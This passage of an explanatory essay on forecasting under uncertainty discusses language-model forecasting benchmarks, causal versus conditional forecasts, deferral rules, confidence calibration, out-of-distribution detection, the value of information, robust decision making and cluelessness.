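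The more capable models gave wider ranges than the weaker ones, so they were not simply more overconfident. An outcome should exceed a forecaster's 90% value only one time in ten, but measles outcomes 16 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 90% values 79% of the time on average. The more capable models set those values higher, so outcomes exceeded them less often. A hospital that prepared for the 90% value would have had too few beds in most seasons, and would have run short more often with a weaker model. The more capable models' worse CRPS comes from forecasts that were far too high, and a few enormous errors can outweigh many small improvements.

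Whether greater capability is a liability therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake. An absurdly high forecast would harm a health department that orders vaccine in proportion to it, but might not harm one deciding only whether to open an extra ward. An official would probably also notice if a forecast exceeded the state's population. The finding applies to the models tested, and companies have since released more capable ones.

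### Knowing what the numbers are

Merrill and colleagues tested whether the models did badly because they didn't know what they were forecasting. When the researchers named the country and the starting date of its COVID-19 data, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models now tended to forecast better. Labeling the house price data helped nearly as much. Labels helped less with measles and the simulated epidemics, and not at all with hyperinflation.

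Ignorance of history does not explain the last result. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the country's economy during each of the 12 episodes, 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that inflation might stabilise after a currency reform, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue made little difference for hyperinflation or COVID-19.

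Partial knowledge of a process does not help a forecaster who ignores it. This also happened on Kahneman's textbook team, where one member knew how long such projects took and still guessed two years. The Brazilian case is stranger because the model's output included the relevant fact while it was making the forecast.

The COVID-19 result also needs caution. The models were probably trained on a lot of text about the pandemic, so a country and a date may have helped them recall what happened, which they could not do for the next epidemic. A vaguer label for the measles data identified it only as numbers for a communicable disease in a population. This label gave no such help, yet the correlation at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. This result is more encouraging because a forecaster in a new outbreak would have at least the information in that label.

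### Forecasts inside a game

Real epidemics and inflations are few, and each happens only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids both problems by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60, which includes the history of each civilisation's treasury, territory and so on. The game then continues, and the researchers score forecasts for points between turn 90 and turn 270.

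The models' errors grew the further ahead they forecast. For nine language models, the average CRPS, scaled so that different quantities are comparable, rose from 0.134 at 30 turns to 0.639 at 210 turns, nearly five times as much. The average Brier score on yes/no questions rose from 0.205 to 0.264, after peaking at 0.287. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the longest range. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so the errors didn't come from misreading the reports.

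Merrill and colleagues first noticed their pattern in this game. More capable models forecast better at 30 turns (correlation +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42). The difference came from quantities that can collapse, such as the treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. More capable models stayed slightly ahead in forecasting the number of technologies a civilisation knows, which can never go down.

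Freeciv is good for testing forecasts because nobody can have read about the outcome of a new game. But its computer players follow fixed rules and don't adapt as human opponents would, so a forecaster who does well in the game might not predict real governments well.

### What happens and what would happen if

People often want a forecast to help them decide what to do. A minister may ask how many cases there will be if she closes the schools. Her question can be read in two ways, which can have different answers.

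Suppose a game has 100 civilisations, 50 rich and 50 poor. Whatever their form of government, 90% of the rich ones and 30% of the poor ones survive to the end. Forty of the rich and ten of the poor become republics. Among the 50 republics, 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 39 survive, or 78%. Among the other 50 civilisations, 10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3 = 21 survive, or 42%.

A forecaster who learns only that a civilisation has become a republic should give it a 78% chance of surviving. This is a conditional forecast, written P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* given that *X* happened. If a player instead picks a civilisation at random and makes it a republic, its chance of surviving is 60%, the same as without the change, because changing the government doesn't make a civilisation rich. This is a causal forecast, written P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if somebody brings *X* about.

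A conditional forecast based on past cases can be perfectly calibrated and still badly mislead the player, who might expect becoming a republic to raise her civilisation's chance of survival from 42% to 78%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. She needs to know why some civilisations become republics, compare republics with equally rich civilisations that aren't republics, or run an experiment.

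Checking a causal forecast is also difficult. If the minister closes the schools, nobody can see what would have happened if they had stayed open, so forecasting tournaments usually can't score such questions. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues can copy a saved game, change one thing in the copy and play on from both versions.

The tests so far cover two changes, making a civilisation a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine language models gained from taking the change into account, by between 0.013 and 0.062 on average. As a check, one model was given a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. This suggests that the models respond to the change itself as well as to the word "if". But the gains are modest and the tests are small. Adding gold is also an easy case, because it obviously makes a treasury larger. Language models have read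 about far more events than controlled experiments, and these tests are too simple to show whether the models can reliably tell which past cases reveal causes.

### A trend that continued

Forecasts of AI progress are a counterexample to the idea, which Merrill's results might suggest, that forecasters who see rapid growth should expect it to stop. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with what AI systems achieved. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, while the median forecast was 60%. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 2% (or 24% counting a newly announced model) to 40.7%, while the median forecast was 40%.

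The survey's forecasters correctly expected rapid progress to continue. Somebody who gave extra weight to the status quo, as Metaculus tells its AI forecasters to do, would have done badly. A forecast of no change would have been 48 points too low on OSWorld, compared with about 13 for the median forecast. The survey's largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

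A handful of tests over one year doesn't prove that people should always extend trends in AI. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so progress on any one test has to level off even if AI keeps improving. Forecasters might do better to ask what drives the progress, such as companies adding computing power, and whether anything is about to interrupt it.

Expecting things to stay the same was wrong for these tests, and expecting growth to continue was wrong for the epidemics. A forecaster can't tell which rule to use from the curve alone, because an epidemic and a new technology can look identical for the first 60 days. She also has to know something about the process that produces the numbers, though perhaps not much. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 new cases of a disease this week, and the number doubles every week. If nobody catches it twice, the doubling must end within 14 weeks, because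 the city would run out of people to infect. She can work that out without knowing which virus it is. But health officials might stop the outbreak in week five, and she can't tell from the curve or the size of the city whether they will.

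## Acting when a heuristic may no longer apply

A forecaster who can't tell whether officials will stop an outbreak in week five can at least decline to give a figure for week six. Doctors refer difficult cases to specialists for a similar reason. An agent that could tell when its guesses were unsafe could use a heuristic for ordinary cases and hand over the rest, so it would need certain knowledge much less often.

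### When to hand a case over

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the standard rule for deferring to a 1970 paper by Chow. In its simplest form, the rule is to act only if

chance of error × cost of an error < cost of deferring

Suppose a doctor has a 5% chance of misdiagnosing a patient, a misdiagnosis causes a loss of 100 (in money or harm), and referring the patient to a specialist who is always right causes a loss of 2. If she makes the diagnosis herself, her expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 2, so she should refer the patient. She should decide alone only if her chance of error is below 2/100, or 2%. If the specialist is wrong 1% of the time, the expected loss from referring is 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, still less than 5.

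*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But a rough idea is often enough. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), deferring is a fifth as bad as an error, so anyone who knows that she is more than 80% likely to be right should act, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

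A bigger difficulty is that the doctor estimated her 5% from familiar cases. Suppose she improves until she misdiagnoses 1% of her patients. Her expected loss falls to 1, so she stops referring them. Then a new disease arrives, and she misdiagnoses half the people who have it. If she can't tell them from her other patients, her overall error rate passes 2% once more than about one patient in 49 has the new disease, and she should go back to referring everybody. If she can tell them apart, she needs to refer only those with the new disease. She can't tell from her old records which situation she is in.

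Deferring to a specialist also fails if the specialist relies on a rule that has stopped working in the same way. For example, clinicians in Bunia sent samples to the laboratory, but its test could not detect the virus.

### Confidence on hard and unfamiliar cases

Low confidence is the obvious warning sign that a heuristic may no longer apply, though language models' confidence is not always accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, as people tend to be. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34.2% but succeeded 9.6% of the time. Models that reason before answering were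 much better calibrated on the lifespan questions overall, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an average success rate of 54.2%.

Knowing the odds helps an agent only if it acts on them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small language models on trivia questions. The prompt gave a threshold, such as 75%, and told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was lower. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Moon reports that four leading models in an earlier study did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they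 had always abstained.

A separate program can instead apply the threshold to a corrected version of the model's confidence. Moon found that this worked better than the extra line at a 50% threshold when the correction came from the same questions. When the correction came from a different set of trivia questions, the program did worse than the extra line at a 75% threshold.

Those questions were hard, but most were of a familiar kind. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied a clearer change by adding simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise to satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 image models, each with a simple classifier trained on its output. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models remained overconfident. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers made the rest more accurate. This benefit disappeared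 as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident models, setting those answers aside made the rest less accurate.

Under moderate cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 percentage points for models that had trained on satellite or aerial images and 24 for models that had trained on ordinary photographs. Rescaling the models' confidence to fit clear images did not help, because those images contain no information about clouds. Another method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

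Newer image models give some grounds for optimism. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent models were less confident on familiar images than their accuracy warranted. On unfamiliar images, their confidence rose relative to their accuracy, which partly offset the original error. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removed this offset. Under the most severe distortions, one model's confidence was further from its accuracy with the correction than without it. So a correction that passes every test on familiar cases can make an agent less safe on new ones.

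Methods for language models carry over better in some tests. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities the models assign to their own words. The method's mathematical guarantee doesn't hold when the kind of question changes, so a user can't prove that the error will stay low on the next kind.

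### Recognising an unfamiliar case

An agent could instead ask directly whether a case resembles the ones it learned from. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a result from 2022 showing that no method can learn to do this in general. The learner sees *n* familiar examples, *S*, and an algorithm *A* turns them into a detector, *A*(*S*). The detector then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, on which its expected loss is *R*. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

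E[ *R*(*A*(*S*)) − lowest possible *R* ] ≤ ε(*n*)

where ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The algorithm has to achieve this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases that might arise.

This fails when the two kinds of case overlap. Suppose patients with a familiar disease and patients with a new one can both have a fever of 39°C. The best detector flags everyone with that fever if most of them have the new disease, and no one if few do. The doctor's records of the familiar disease are the same either way, so she can't use them to choose between the detectors.

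Detecting unfamiliar cases can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a machine must reject fake coins by weight after examining only genuine ones. If a fake can have any weight that no genuine coin has, it might weigh 7.1234 grams when genuine coins weigh 7.1233 and 7.1235, and no finite sample of genuine coins rules this out. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar cases are always some minimum distance from familiar ones. If every fake differs from every genuine coin by more than 0.1 grams, the machine can accept any coin within 0.1 grams of one it has examined. It will never accept a fake, and after enough examples it will rarely reject a genuine coin.

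Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without a minimum distance if the two kinds don't overlap and one of them is spread smoothly enough. These assumptions are reasonable in many settings, but they are about cases the agent has never seen. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

The choice of what to measure is often decisive, as it was with Zaire and Bundibugyo infections. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to classify things may never learn to measure what matters. They trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common detection method to pick out pictures of dogs. Given one familiar picture and one dog, the method would rank the dog as stranger only about 54% of the time. The training had not required the network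 to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors check whether a network is uncertain or its internal response is unusual, and that neither is the same as detecting a new kind of case. A network might be uncertain about a blurred picture of a cat, even though cats are familiar. An aeroplane might have features that make a network trained only on cats and dogs confident that it is a dog. Larger networks and more training data don't remove this problem, though some detectors work reasonably well on standard tests, where the unfamiliar pictures are often very different from the familiar ones.

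Sometimes only a run of results shows that a rule no longer works. If a doctor who is normally wrong 5% of the time misdiagnoses four of her next ten patients, chance alone would produce a run at least that bad about once in 1,000 times. She has good reason to suspect something new, even if each patient looked ordinary. But by then she has made four mistakes, at a cost of 400, and she can notice the run only because someone told her the outcomes. She also has to act on her suspicion, unlike the model that kept extending the trend even though its output mentioned Brazil's currency reform.

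### Buying information

An agent that can't tell whether its rule applies can sometimes find out with a small experiment. Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether her usual wheat will suit the soil of a new valley. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it will. If it does, she will make $100,000 there over ten years, and if it doesn't, she will lose $80,000. Planting the whole valley is worth 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $80,000 = $28,000 on average.

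If a test plot would settle the question, she could plant the valley only if the wheat suits it, which is worth 0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000. The test is therefore worth up to $32,000 to her. Her 60% is only a guess, but a rough guess is enough to decide whether to test, because a $10,000 test is worth buying whenever the true chance is between 10% and 87.5%. To decide whether to plant the valley without a test, she needs to know whether the chance is above or below 44%.

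If the test gives the right answer only 80% of the time, its value falls to $13,600. If she were already 95% sure of the wheat, the same test would be worth nothing, because she would plant even after a bad result.

The test plot also has to resemble the rest of the valley. A plot on the best soil, or one planted in an unusually wet year, could mislead her, so she needs to judge similarity here too. Experiments also take time, and some are too dangerous to run. A doctor can't test whether a drug is fatal by giving it to a patient.

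### Keeping a way back

The farmer could also rent the valley one year at a time. Suppose her gains or losses arrive evenly over the ten years and the first harvest shows whether the wheat suits the soil. If it doesn't, she leaves after losing $8,000. Renting is worth 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $8,000 = $56,800 before any extra cost, compared with $28,000 if she commits for all ten years. She doesn't need to predict what might go wrong, as long as she notices it in time to leave.

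The freedom to leave is worth $28,800 in this example, and she may have to pay for it in higher rent. It is worth much less if the damage appears late. If salt builds up in the soil while the wheat looks healthy, and she finds out only after losing $64,000, the freedom to leave is worth $6,400.

Some harms can't be undone. A farmer who introduces a new insect to control pests can stop releasing it, but she can't collect the insects that have already spread. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A doctor who delays treatment to keep her options open may lose the chance to save the patient.

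### Choosing what works in many futures

A city building a sea wall can't run a small experiment first or easily start again. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed robust decision making for such problems. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* illustrates the method with flood walls. Analysts calculate how each design would perform in many plausible futures. They use the results to improve the designs and to add futures in which the designs' performance differs more clearly, then repeat the analysis until they understand the trade-offs.

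Suppose a city considers three walls. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage, in millions of dollars.

| Wall | Small sea-level rise | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| High | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Low, with foundations for raising it later | 20 | 55 | 95 |

The extendable wall is never the cheapest option, but it never costs more than $15 million above the cheapest. The low wall could cost $120 million more than the cheapest option, and the high wall $70 million more. The city can work this out without deciding how likely each future is.

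The safer, extendable wall can cost more on average. If the chances of a small, moderate and large rise are 80%, 15% and 5%, the low wall costs $24 million on average and the extendable one $29 million. A city that knew those chances and could afford the worst case would save $5 million on average by building the low wall.

One way to choose is robust satisficing, which extends Simon's idea of settling for good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. If the city can accept a cost of $100 million, the high wall and the extendable wall both meet that limit in every future. If it can accept only $60 million, the low wall and the extendable wall each meet the limit in two futures, and the high wall meets it in none.

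Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss two challenges to this approach. The first is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. Someone who prefers a wall because it passes in two futures out of three seems to treat the three as about equally likely, and dividing "large rise" into ten futures would change the count. The second is that it is unclear why anyone should settle for a good enough option. With a limit of $100 million, the rule gives no way to choose between the high wall and the extendable one, though the extendable one is much cheaper in two futures and only slightly more expensive in the third. The city could avoid this by choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the extendable wall.

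No version of the method protects against a future that nobody listed. If the next flood comes from the river behind the city, all three walls may fail. Analysts can reduce this danger by asking more people what could go wrong, but they can't know when the list is complete.

### Heuristics for clueless agents

The problem of missing futures is most severe for people who care about all the consequences of their actions, however distant. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) starts from everyday choices such as whether to get up early. That choice affects whom a person meets and what she gets done, which in turn affects other people for centuries. These distant effects might matter far more than anything she can foresee, and she has no idea whether they will be good or bad. She therefore seems unable to justify either option, which Thorstad and Mogensen call the problem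 of decision paralysis. If she tries to work out the effects anyway, she will never finish, so decision-making becomes far too demanding.

Their solution uses Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns whether a choice is right, and procedural rationality, which concerns whether the person chose in a sensible way. Someone with limited time and knowledge can sensibly use a heuristic that simplifies or ignores long-term effects. Whether a particular heuristic is sensible depends on the problem.

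The forum post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* argues that people can often see which ways of deciding work well in daily life, but that success there gives little reason to expect success over thousands of years, where different causes may dominate. It also rejects the paper's appeal to the trade-off between bias and variance. That trade-off favoured the hospitals' simple rule at 20 patients because the rule's bias was only 2 days. With a bias of 10 days, its squared error would be 10² + 20/20 = 101, compared with 10 for the flexible rule. A consideration that nobody has thought of can add a bias of any size to either rule, and making a rule simple does not prevent this.

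In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) develops the objection for people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times. He argues that a heuristic favouring an action doesn't show that the action is better, unless there is some reason to think the heuristic tracks the action's total consequences. He cites Ngo's reply that people also lack precise models and overlook things in ordinary decisions, yet nobody calls them clueless there. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary life we understand the relevant causes much better and have less often discovered something that turned a good plan into a bad one.

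*A case for ignoring unawareness* offers a more ambitious reply. A gambler has seen 99 of the 100 balls in a box, all red, and must bet on the last. If she began by treating every combination of colours as equally likely, she should still give red a 50% chance, because on that assumption the colour of one ball is no evidence about the colour of another. If she began by favouring simple patterns, she should give it more than 99%. She can't prove that either starting point is correct, but betting on red wins if there is a pattern and loses nothing on average if there isn't.

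That is a good argument for learning from experience over choosing at random, but it is weaker when a rule might have become harmful. Baby turtles on a brightly lit beach would probably do better to crawl in a random direction than to follow the light. The essay also proposes assuming that the total effects of most choices differ only modestly, so that a speculative argument about an enormous effect should barely change anyone's mind. This would let people rely on well-measured benefits, such as those of preventing malaria, but the assumption is itself in dispute because the two sides disagree about how large the unforeseen effects are.

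The best reply is the more modest one that Thorstad and Mogensen are mainly defending ordinary decisions, for which they don't have to show that a heuristic tracks the distant future. An elaborate model would leave out the same unknown considerations and take much longer to use. So a person who ignores the next thousand years when she sets her alarm is deciding sensibly, because no available method would serve her better. DiGiovanni could accept most of this, because he thinks people can still act for other reasons, such as honesty and compassion.

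The reply doesn't help a charity that wants to know whether its plan for the distant future will do more good than harm. It shows that the charity's staff may be reasonable, which is no evidence that the plan will work. DiGiovanni suggests getting some evidence by testing forecasting methods in fields where important new considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods stay most accurate as these considerations become more frequent. But such a test could include only considerations that somebody has since discovered.
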